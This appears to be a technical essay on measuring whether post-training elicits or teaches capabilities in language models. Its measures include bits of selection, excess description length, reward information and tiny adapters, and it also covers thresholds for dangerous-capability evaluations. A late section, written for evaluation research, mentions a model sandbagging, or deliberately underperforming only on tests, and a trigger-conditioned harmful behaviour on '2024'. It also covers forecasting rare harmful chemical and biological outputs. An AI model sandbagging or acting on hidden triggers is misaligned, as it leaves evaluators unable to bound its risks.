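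The first reward, which gave partial credit, only had to bring the behaviour close enough to a complete solution for some attempts to earn the pass/fail reward. Each training step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 1,000 would have produced at least one correct program in about half of the steps. Here the scorer contained test cases but no finished program, unlike a scorer that compares each attempt with a known answer.

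A curriculum could replace the partial credit, provided it contained the right intermediate problems. Practice on pattern matching led to nearly complete mastery of the colour-sequence problems, but practice on numerical comparisons of about the same difficulty did not, apparently because they required a different method. On a harder family of problems, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even when it was rewarded for individual test cases. Intermediate rewards help only if they can lead the model to a stage from which it sometimes succeeds.

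Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models (100 million parameters) from scratch to control what they had already seen. The models learned from synthetic arithmetic stories that required two to ten operations. A test answer counted as correct only if every step was also correct. Within 128 attempts, the models solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost none with 15 to 20. Selecting one attempt out of 128 takes 7 bits, so most of the longer problems probably required more than about 7 bits of selection.

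Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on both groups, by up to 42 percentage points. These problems served as a curriculum for the longer ones. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too far beyond the model's range. On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved accuracy with one attempt but never with 128. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails in one attempt but solves when given more, then choosing new problems as it improves. This is close to cumulative selection, with the developers adjusting the size of each gap.

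Pre-training data also mattered. In another experiment, the data covered a full range of problems in one kind of story but only two-operation problems in another. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning on both kinds did not transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to combine more operations in the second kind of story, but only if pre-training had included enough examples of the basic operations in that kind.

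The same study tested two other ways of helping the model solve harder problems. One was mid-training, which here meant supervised learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning. For the same amount of computation, it improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% compared with reinforcement learning alone. The other was rewarding correct intermediate steps, which raised single-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The scorer compared the model's steps with the known solution, much as Dawkins's program compared each copy with the phrase. The benefit of these rewards may have been modest because the training problems were already within the model's reach.

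### Why some attempts at composition fail

Studies from 2026 both support and limit these findings. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training (2026)* used an artificial grammar in which the researchers controlled pre-training and could inspect every rewriting step. On the two hardest groups of problems, the pre-trained model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems from these groups within 16 attempts. Before that training, solving each of these problems therefore probably required more than 8.4 bits of selection. According to the study, reinforcement learning first strengthened the individual rewriting steps and then combined them into shorter procedures.

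In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where composition did not develop. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned arithmetic on 11 relabelled numbers through SFT, then practised chains of three to five problems with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on these longer chains if the SFT examples had included chains of two problems, but none if they had not, even though the model had learned the individual skills. The researchers say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

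The two experiments may differ mainly in their first stage. The string experiment gave the model pairs to practise during reinforcement learning, while the arithmetic experiment went straight to chains of at least three. Without pairs, the first step may have been too large. Lucky guesses could also have weakened the reward, since a random guess among the 11 possible symbols would be correct about 9% of the time.

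Another result from Krishnamurthy and colleagues supports the advice to choose problems just beyond the model's current range. A model that had learned to reason backwards on problems of two to five steps solved 38.9% of longer equations suited to backward reasoning. Reinforcement learning on more short problems lowered this to 25.6%, while training on problems of six to nine steps raised it to 96%.

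In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) are more sceptical about reinforcement learning. They had models of 4 to 32 billion parameters write programs by combining simple operations, and concluded that SFT provided the ability to combine operations, while reinforcement learning maintained it without extending it to deeper combinations. A few SFT examples that could not be solved by a shortcut were enough to provide this ability, but ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. This suggests that whether a curriculum teaches a missing skill depends on whether its examples require that skill, and that adding more examples may not help.

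### A new skill, or elicitation in stages?

Yuan and colleagues regard composition as a new skill, which they define as a strategy that combines existing capabilities to solve problems the model previously couldn't. The model applied what it learned to functions that weren't used in reinforcement learning, so it can't simply have memorised particular pairs of functions.

The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After practice on single string functions it solved about 20%, and after practice that included pairs of string functions it solved about 35%. A model with the string training but without basic Countdown skills failed completely. Practice at combining functions therefore seems to have taught the model something more general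 than string manipulation, but it still needed the basic skills of the new task.

The same results can also be described as eliciting composition in stages. The model could already solve some short combinations, and practice made it more reliable on these, which allowed it to solve longer ones. A threshold can't be used to choose between these descriptions, because the individual stages fall below it while the training as a whole exceeds it. Li and Liu would count crossing a barrier as creating a capability, even when every stage is small.

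The string experiment also leaves unclear what the model knew at the start. Llama had probably seen many nested function calls during pre-training, so it may already have known how to evaluate the inner function before the outer one. The initial fine-tuning covered only single functions and may have encouraged the model to treat every problem as a single function. Reinforcement learning on pairs would then have restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed, which could also explain the transfer to Countdown. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* raises the related concern that, in a large pre-trained model, it is hard to separate new combinations from patterns that pre-training already supported.

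One way to check would be to give the original Llama model, before any fine-tuning, the function definitions and nested problems. If it solved them reliably, the later training would mainly have taught it to use a familiar procedure with functions it had memorised. If it understood each definition but couldn't combine them, there would be a stronger case that reinforcement learning had taught it to compose functions.

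## Is it better to count the information that training puts into the model?

Bits of selection measure how unlikely a behaviour was before training, which can be very different from how much information training had to supply to make it likely.

Suppose we want a base model to always answer English questions in French, which it now does once in 1,024 attempts. Suppose we also want it to state the door code of any of 1,000 employees. Each code is a random number from 1 to 1,024, so at the start the model can only guess. Either task takes 10 bits of selection on a single prompt and 10,000 bits over 1,000 separate prompts.

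The agency can specify what it wants with the sentence "Always answer in French", which has 23 characters, or 184 bits at 8 bits per character. If the agency only has to pick one language from a list of 100, 6.6 bits are enough. The office manager has to supply every code, and because the codes are random, no method can describe them in fewer than 10,000 bits on average.

Training information is the number of bits that training data or rewards put into the model. For an isolated fact, it equals the bits of selection. Both are 33.2 bits for a ten-digit number that somebody drew this morning, for example. The two measures differ when one piece of information changes the model's behaviour on many prompts. The sentence about French is enough only because the model has already learned French, and a model never trained on French would need far more information. Training information therefore seems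 closer than bits of selection to what people mean by elicitation and teaching.

### Sending the answers one at a time

Donoway and colleagues turn this idea into a measure for supervised fine-tuning called excess description length (EDL). They explain it with an example in which Alice and Bob have identical copies of a base model. Alice has a set of questions and their answers, while Bob has only the questions. The two have agreed on every detail of how to train, including the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

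Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as she has. She could send him the weights, but that might take billions of bits. Instead she sends the answers:

1. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's own predictions. An answer to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
2. Bob uses his copy of the model to decode it.
3. Both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical.
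4. Alice encodes the second answer using the updated model, and they continue to the end of the data.

After that, they can go through the same data as many times as they like without Alice sending anything more. The total number of bits she sent is called the prequential description length.

Some of those bits were of no lasting use. If answers vary in ways that nobody could predict, such as in their exact wording, the trained model will still find new answers partly surprising. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model:

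EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n · L_test.

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed for answer i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of answers, and L_test is the average number of bits needed per answer on test questions with the final model. The result is the amount of information in the training answers that the model absorbed and can use on new questions.

In an invented example, two models are trained on the same task with eight answers. Both start with a 1 in 16 chance of giving the right answer, which is a loss of 4 bits, and both end with a test loss of 0.2 bits, which is about an 87% chance. One model already has the ability but has to identify which task it is facing, while the other has to learn how to do the task.

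| | Has the ability | Lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for answers 1 to 8 | 4.0, 0.5, then 0.2 six times | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 |
| Total sent | 5.7 | 18.0 |
| Eight answers under the final model | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| EDL | 4.1 | 16.4 |

Bits of selection are the same for both models. EDL depends on the whole course of training, and it is four times as large for the model that had to learn the task.

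### What counts as information the model can use

Donoway and colleagues work through several toy models of learning, beginning with random labels. If every training answer is an independent random choice among k labels, each takes log₂ k bits to send. A new random answer takes just as many bits after training, so EDL is zero. The model may have memorised the training answers, but that doesn't help it with new questions. Experimenters can use this as a control. If they shuffle the answers and EDL stays well above zero, something is wrong with the measurement.

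It also means that the EDL of the door codes depends on which test questions the evaluator chooses. If the questions are about new employees, EDL is zero however many codes the model has memorised. If they are about the same 1,000 employees, EDL approaches 10,000 bits as training comes to cover all of them.

The choice matters most for rare abilities. In another toy model, a rule saves bits on a small share of the questions, and its contribution to the average improvement is the saving multiplied by the share. A rule that saves 10 bits on one question in 1,000 improves the average by only 0.01 bits per question. A model could therefore gain a striking new ability that matters for a few prompts, and its EDL on a broad test would hardly change.

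Donoway and colleagues offer a toy model, which they call hypothesis collapse, to explain how a single example can elicit a capability. The learner considers m possible rules equally likely, and one example eliminates all but one of them. The learner's uncertainty about the rule falls by log₂ m bits, even if the example's label is only "yes" or "no". They also state that the mutual information between a label and the rule can be this large when the label's entropy is small. This can't be right, because the mutual information between two variables never exceeds the entropy of either one.

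Suppose only one of 1,024 rules predicts "yes" for a certain question. The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1024, so seeing it provides 10 bits and identifies the correct rule. In the other 1,023 out of 1,024 cases, the learner sees "no", eliminates one rule and gains about 0.0014 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits, well below the one-bit limit for a yes/no answer.

If a learner is equally likely to answer in French or English, the first example gives it one bit, which settles the language of every later answer. That saves one bit on each later prompt, or 1,000 bits over the next 1,000 prompts. One example can have such a large effect when the model already has a few well-developed ways of responding and training only has to select one.

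Format can distort EDL as it distorts benchmark scores, because the first few examples may mainly teach the model how to format its answers. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. Otherwise an experimenter could mistake the rapid early drop in loss from learning the format for a sign that the model already had the capability.

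### How little information can be enough?

Restricting how much the weights can change also limits the information that training puts into a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the base model and one with all its parameters trained. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

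These counts limit how much information training can add. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. The parameters to train were chosen at random, so the choice adds no information about the task. In the most favourable cases, then, 1,600 bits or fewer closed half the gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Some of that improvement could come from fixing the format, which takes little information.

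*Bits That Count* (2026) measures EDL directly on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's maximum performance. Eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

A result like this would be circular if the researchers had sorted the tasks into elicitation and teaching by how much information they required. The best safeguard is to teach a model the missing knowledge deliberately, so that it is known to be there. Donoway and colleagues describe such an experiment in a preview of companion work. Models first learned a prerequisite skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then trained on a task that required it. Learning the skill first cut the information needed by a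 factor of about 10 to 100. It also changed how EDL grew with the amount of data, from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern.

This supports the claim that EDL depends on what a model already has. Like bits of selection, EDL varies with the starting model. But it also shows why it varies, since the multiplication lesson added the missing knowledge.

The same preview gives thresholds beyond which training an adapter works less well than training the whole model. An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where A and B together contain far fewer numbers than W. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters start to perform worse at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter for elicitation, and above 1 bit per parameter for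 teaching. A million-parameter adapter would therefore start to perform worse at about 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation, but only above a million bits for teaching.

The difference is large, but its meaning isn't clear. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The teaching threshold is close to that figure, so adapters may be running out of room. Elicitation reaches its threshold at 20 to 200 times fewer bits per parameter, when there should be plenty of room left. A small adapter may be able to hold the few bits required but not reach the parts of the network where they would have an effect. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis of the thresholds is still an open question. Until it is answered, the numbers are better evidence that the two cases differ than of where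 to draw the line between them.

### How much information is in a reward?

EDL applies only to supervised fine-tuning, but a similar count is possible for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If Alice and Bob use the same random numbers when they sample, their models will produce identical attempts. Alice then doesn't have to send any text, only whether each attempt passed. When the chance of passing is p, a pass/fail result carries on average

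H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is 1 bit when p is one half, and less for any other value.

| Chance of passing | Bits of selection | Average bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 1/64 | 6 | 0.12 | 8.6 |
| 1/1024 | 10 | 0.011 | 89 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 0.00002 | 49,000 |

If the base model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts, that many attempts provide about 11.4 bits. On average, one attempt succeeds and provides 10 of these bits, and all the failures together provide the other 1.4. As *sft v rl* (2025) observes, one rare success can carry log₂(1/p) bits, but the average per attempt is small once we include the failures. The bits of selection for a behaviour are the information that training gains from learning that an attempt has succeeded.

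Supervised fine-tuning supplies much more information than reinforcement learning. A 1,000-token solution carries 500 bits if the model needs half a bit to encode each token. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that when attempts are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning. Pre-training also supplies far more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly calculates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage in its weights for every token of its training text.

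Thinking Machines used this argument to predict that very small adapters would be enough for reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible for this model, has 3 million parameters, and it did as well as training every weight. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's pre-training included data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

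The 320,000 bits are an upper limit, which the run could reach only if half of the attempts at every problem succeeded. If the success rate were 10% or 90% on every problem, the total would be about 150,000 bits. The adapter's success is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because even 3 million parameters can store many times more than 320,000 bits.

Pass/fail rewards put little information into a model, but it doesn't follow that reinforcement learning can only bring out what the base model already has. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports this inference as a common argument and calls the success of reinforcement learning puzzling in light of it. 320,000 bits is 40 kilobytes, enough for a computer program of about a thousand lines. Thinking Machines counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, which would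 allow up to about 660 kilobytes. Limits of this size rule out teaching a model an encyclopaedia through pass/fail rewards, but not teaching it a method.

### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the capacity much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, breaks each weight matrix into its main directions and uses fixed random matrices to define a few ways of adjusting them. Training sets only how much of each adjustment to apply. Many layers can share these amounts, so the method can train as few as one parameter.

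Reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, by training only 13 parameters of 16 bits each. Together they take up 208 bits, not much more than the text "Always answer in French". The run made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, about 90,000 attempts in total, so its rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The final model could have kept at most 208 of them. Rewards can therefore supply hundreds of times more information than the model needs to retain.

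It is unclear how much the 13 parameters improved the score on GSM8K. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, which would make the gain 15 percentage points. But the paper's table gives it as 88.2%, which would make the gain about 3 points. The table lists 76.0% for a smaller model. Its scores for untrained models come from earlier work, so a different prompt or scoring method might explain the gap.

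Results on harder problems are more informative. Here the models trained on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems, and the table gives averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Few parameters | All parameters | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 13 parameters | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 196 parameters | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 196 parameters | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
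| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 392 parameters | 37.2 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

These runs show that most of the improvement in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needs very little new information. A few hundred bits can't contain solutions to the test problems or any substantial body of mathematics, so the base model must already have had either the knowledge behind the correct answers or the abilities needed to work them out.

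However, 196 parameters achieve 87% of the gain for one model but only 29% for another of the same size. On AIME 2024, the second model scored 26.7% with 392 parameters and 40.0% with all of them. The difference is only four problems, but the hardest problems may need more information than a tiny adapter can hold.

The choice of model also matters. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed fewer parameters than Llama at every scale on GSM8K, and suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pre-training. If so, its 13 trained parameters may mainly have directed it towards material it had already been trained on. A small number of bits also doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new, since a short description can sometimes specify a procedure the model has never carried out.

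Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with such small adapters. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning has to treat every token as equally important, so the adapter uses capacity on wording as well as method. In reinforcement learning, only features that correlate with success are rewarded consistently, and the rest average out. But the supplied solutions were not in the model's own style. The researchers note that the results might change if the model trained on its own outputs, which would take much less capacity to imitate.

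This makes it harder to use training information to separate elicitation from teaching. The same base model needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger on the same task under supervised fine-tuning, even though it started with the same capabilities. A large amount of training information may mean that the capability was missing, or only that the training method was inefficient. A small amount is more informative, because it shows that the model needed little information to learn to do the task.

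### Does the shape of the curve provide a line?

Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training procedure and recommend keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison. In the invented example, if someone trained the model that already had the ability with a much lower learning rate, its losses might fall as gradually as the other model's. Its EDL would then also be 16.4 bits, although its ability had not changed.

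Their analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, where most of the contested cases are. They make no claim about mechanism either. A high EDL means that a model's predictions improved a great deal, but the improvement could come from understanding, memorisation or some statistical regularity in the data.

Like bits of selection, EDL has no threshold that separates elicitation from teaching. Donoway and colleagues propose looking instead at how EDL per training example changes as the dataset grows. In elicitation, it falls from the start, because the first examples provide nearly everything the model needs. In teaching, it rises at first, because the model has to learn several things before it can answer new questions well.

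Their toy model of this process has K separate facts, each worth Δ bits, and every training example contains one fact chosen at random. EDL per example is then approximately

(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

For small n, this grows in proportion to n. It peaks at n ≈ 1.79K and then falls, approaching KΔ/n. With the 1,000 door codes, the peak is at about 1,790 examples, when each example has contributed about 3 bits on average.

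The shape is better justified than a fixed number of bits, because it reflects whether training is still supplying missing pieces. But in the toy model, the distinction is also partly one of degree. The formula above is an approximation for large K. In the exact averages for small K, EDL per example falls from the start if one fact is missing, stays level for the first two examples and then falls if two are missing, and rises at first if three or more are missing. In this model, the line between elicitation and teaching is therefore a threshold of three missing pieces. One new fact would count as elicitation, even if it were the ten-digit number that the model couldn't have known.

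The experimenter can also miss the rise. If a task has 100 missing facts, the peak comes at about 179 examples, so an experiment whose smallest dataset has 500 examples will show only the fall. Smaller datasets would help, but EDL is noisiest there, because Donoway and colleagues estimate that the relative error in EDL per example shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A low learning rate can also produce a rising curve when the model already had the capability, because any gradual improvement makes the first few examples look unproductive.

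The shape of the curve is most useful for comparing models under the same training procedure. A developer who wants to know whether a model already has the chemistry knowledge needed for some task can train one copy on the task directly and give another copy a lesson in the relevant chemistry first. If the lesson makes little difference to the curve, the model probably had the knowledge already, provided the lesson worked. If the lesson cuts the information needed by a factor of 10 or 100 and removes the initial rise, as the multiplication lesson did, the knowledge was probably missing.

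## Which thresholds have a reason behind them?

Researchers have put the line between elicitation and teaching at 7, 10 or 13 bits, mostly because those thresholds matched the number of attempts they could run. The classification of the dice problems changed between 10 and 13 bits, so anyone who uses a threshold needs a reason for choosing it. A good reason should pass three tests.

One test of a threshold is whether researchers can set it without first looking at which behaviours will fall on each side. Without this test, a researcher who wanted to call the dice training elicitation could choose 13 bits.

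Another test is whether the verdict stays the same when the same behaviour is described in a different but harmless way, for instance by counting 100 questions as one task instead of separately. A redescription is harmless only if it changes neither which outputs succeed nor how hard they are to produce. Some redescriptions do change the difficulty, as in an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses. Many people can work out that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but may not find the prime factors of 1,591 when asked for them. The two answers have the same content, but the second takes more work, so a higher count for it would be correct.

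The last test is whether knowing which side of the threshold a behaviour falls on helps us predict something besides the count, such as whether training will succeed or, as with the EDL thresholds, when a small adapter will fall behind.

### The budget of the training run

A pass/fail reward has nothing to reinforce until the model succeeds at least once. One could therefore put the threshold at the base-2 logarithm of the number of attempts in the run, which is about 20 bits for a million attempts and about 30 for a billion.

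Suppose a run makes 2²⁰ attempts (about a million) at one problem, and the model doesn't improve before its first success. If the solution takes 17 bits of selection, the model will find it about eight times on average, and one run in 3,000 will miss it. At 20 bits, the chance of at least one success is 63%, at 23 bits it is 12%, and at 30 bits it is 0.1%. The threshold is therefore imprecise by about three bits on each side, but a run will almost certainly miss a behaviour ten bits above it.

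Real runs divide their attempts among many problems. Thinking Machines' run on Llama made about 320,000 attempts in total (18.3 bits), but only 32 at each problem (5 bits). The larger figure applies if success on any problem teaches the model a method that helps with the rest. If the problems have nothing in common, like the door codes, only the 32 attempts at each problem count towards solving it.

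This threshold passes the independence test, because developers choose the size of a run based on cost. It also passes the redescription test, because the reward already determines which outputs count as successes and which questions are scored together. Its predictions are useful but narrow. Partial credit or a curriculum can lead a model past the threshold in stages, as happened in the puzzle game about sorting robots, and the limit doesn't apply to SFT on outside examples.

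The threshold also works badly as a definition of elicitation. Pass/fail training can directly reinforce only what the model produces within the training budget, so everything it directly reinforces would count as elicited. That would include a random eight-digit number the model had no way of knowing, since a run of a billion attempts would hit it about ten times. A training run's budget helps predict whether the run will succeed, but it doesn't determine whether the result is new.

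### The budget of the person who matters

People who assess a model's risks usually want to know what someone else could get it to do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. To bound the risk from misuse, a developer has a red team stand in for the people it is worried about and try to elicit the dangerous behaviour. The bound holds only if the red team is at least as capable as those people. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled.

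A person who can make 10,000 attempts and recognise a success can apply about 13 bits of selection. Someone who can't tell a working chemical synthesis from a plausible wrong one gains little from a model that gets it right once in 10,000 attempts.

When a behaviour would be harmful even once, a developer has to count all users' attempts together. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If each query had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a behaviour, selecting that behaviour would take about 30 bits, but it would still occur about once a day across a billion daily queries.

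Queries also differ widely in how likely they are to produce a given behaviour. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful information. In most experiments, they used the probability of a particular harmful sentence or a keyword in it. They found that they could forecast how the highest probability p grows with the number of queries n. To do this, they assume that log(−log p) falls linearly with log n. Since −log p is proportional to bits of selection, the bits needed with the best query fall as a power of n.

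Suppose the best of 100 queries needs 20 bits and the best of 1,000 needs 10. The method then predicts about 5 bits for the best of 10,000 queries and 2.5 for the best of 100,000. A developer who tested 100 queries might conclude that the behaviour takes about a million attempts to produce, but if users sent 100,000 queries, the best of them would produce it about once in six attempts.

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the most productive query among 10,000 to 90,000. They found that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten (3.3 bits) of the actual probability. Each forecast is based on the ten highest probabilities in the smaller set, so it is sensitive to which queries that set contains.

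The actor's budget passes the independence test because it is a fact about the actor. It passes the redescription test if success means any output that serves the actor's purpose, however it is worded. It also predicts what the actor can achieve, which makes it the most useful threshold for decisions. However, it changes with prices. If 1,000 attempts cost a dollar, then $1,000 buys a million attempts, or about 20 bits. Each halving of the price adds a bit, so a thousandfold fall would raise the budget to about 30 bits. By this threshold, the model would then have gained a capability that takes 25 bits, even though its weights had not changed.

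Redwood Research recommends repeating evaluations as methods improve, which works while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw them, and no red team can match the whole research community. An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model instead of sampling from it. The decision to release the weights should depend on the total resources an attacker would need to get the behaviour, whether by eliciting the capability or teaching it.

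The distinction does matter for another purpose Redwood Research describes, bounding what a model might do by itself in deployment. Training the model directly on the dangerous task may teach it the task. Redwood Research notes that even GPT-2 could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Developers can train on different tasks from the ones they test, but the model might then sandbag, or deliberately underperform, only on the test. A dangerous behaviour could therefore appear to need 30 bits in an evaluation but need only 1 in deployment.

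### The physical limit

Some people may prefer a fixed threshold. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd estimates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. The estimate relies on a theorem in quantum mechanics that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this limit to the energy of all the matter within the observable horizon, then multiplies by the age of the universe. If every operation were an attempt, 10¹²⁰ attempts would correspond to about 399 bits. Lloyd works only to orders of magnitude, so this figure could be off by a few bits.

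Every real attempt takes many operations. By a common rule of thumb, a language model uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations for a 1,000-token answer. This lowers the limit to about 355 bits, even if each arithmetic operation counts as a single elementary operation.

Smaller physical limits are also far above the disputed cases. Lloyd's earlier paper, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculates that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, which gives about 169 bits for one second. All the computers built up to about 2001 had together performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations, or 104 bits, according to a deliberately high estimate in the later paper. The experiments on mathematics and programming give conflicting results for behaviours between roughly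 3 and 17 bits.

The physical limit doesn't depend on which verdict anyone prefers, and it supports one firm prediction, that ordinary sampling will never produce a behaviour above it. But it fails the redescription test. If a model answers each of 100 independent questions correctly once in 16 attempts, each answer takes 4 bits and the whole set takes 400, which is above the limit. Yet someone with an answer key could collect the correct answers one at a time in about 1,600 attempts.

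### With the model and without it

A different approach is to compare how much work it takes to reach a behaviour with the model and without it. Aaronson uses this kind of comparison to answer a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind. A waterfall turns each of its possible starting states into a different final state. If each starting state stands for a chess position, we can label each final state with a good move in the corresponding position. Under this labelling, the waterfall computes chess moves. Philosophers who use the argument conclude that the meaning of any computation depends on an observer.

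Aaronson argues that to play chess with the waterfall, we would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into a starting state, and another for reading the move from the final state. For any reasonable way of encoding the states, these procedures would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem themselves. He therefore conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory.

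The claim that any trained model is a reweighting of any base model resembles the waterfall argument, because the reward can supply the whole capability, just as the labels can supply the whole computation. Aaronson's reply suggests a better standard. A model has a capability if reaching it from the model takes far fewer bits than reaching it from scratch. The ten-digit number that somebody drew this morning takes about 33 bits to specify either way, so the model didn't have it. A lucky guess at an AIME answer also takes no fewer bits with the model than without it, so this comparison accounts for the chance baseline. By contrast, "Always answer in French" takes 184 bits with the model, while a program that answered questions in French without one would be enormous.

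Aaronson adds a condition from complexity theory. Its counterpart for language models is that whatever brings out a capability must be too small to contain it, which rules out a prompt that includes the answer. Theorists use the original condition to identify the hardest problems among those a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They count a problem as among the hardest if a weaker procedure, such as a computer with a very small working memory, could solve all the others with help from a solver for that one. If they allowed any polynomial-time procedure, every problem would count, because the procedure could ignore the help and solve the others alone.

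Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn such a comparison into a measure. The hypothesis in the title holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge in pre-training and that later training merely brings it to the surface. To make this precise, they define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ:

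C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

The conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ) is the same minimum for programs that can also read the model's weights θ without counting them towards their length. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

In these terms, the hypothesis says that there are many useful tasks for which C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small.

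No method can calculate these minimum lengths in general, so the experiments give upper bounds. The programs were Python scripts that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. Standard software libraries didn't count towards the length. On GSM8K, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A script that ran a model without adapting it took 2,952 bits, so the adaptation added about 1,400. On translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

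Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, the best program they found for Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of GSM8K. With pre-trained weights, the best program solved 67.6% but was about 5 million bits long. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits did little better than programs of that length. The post-training data included training problems for the same benchmark, which may explain part of this reduction in length.

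Five million bits is only about 1/20,000 of the model's own size, so the program can't have contained a comparable model. The result for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, is harder to interpret because its GSM8K score kept rising until the program reached about 50 billion bits. At 16 bits per parameter, all of SmolLM3's weights take up 48 billion bits. A program that long could contain an entire trained model and run it without using the original, so by Aaronson's condition the comparison is no evidence of what SmolLM3 already had.

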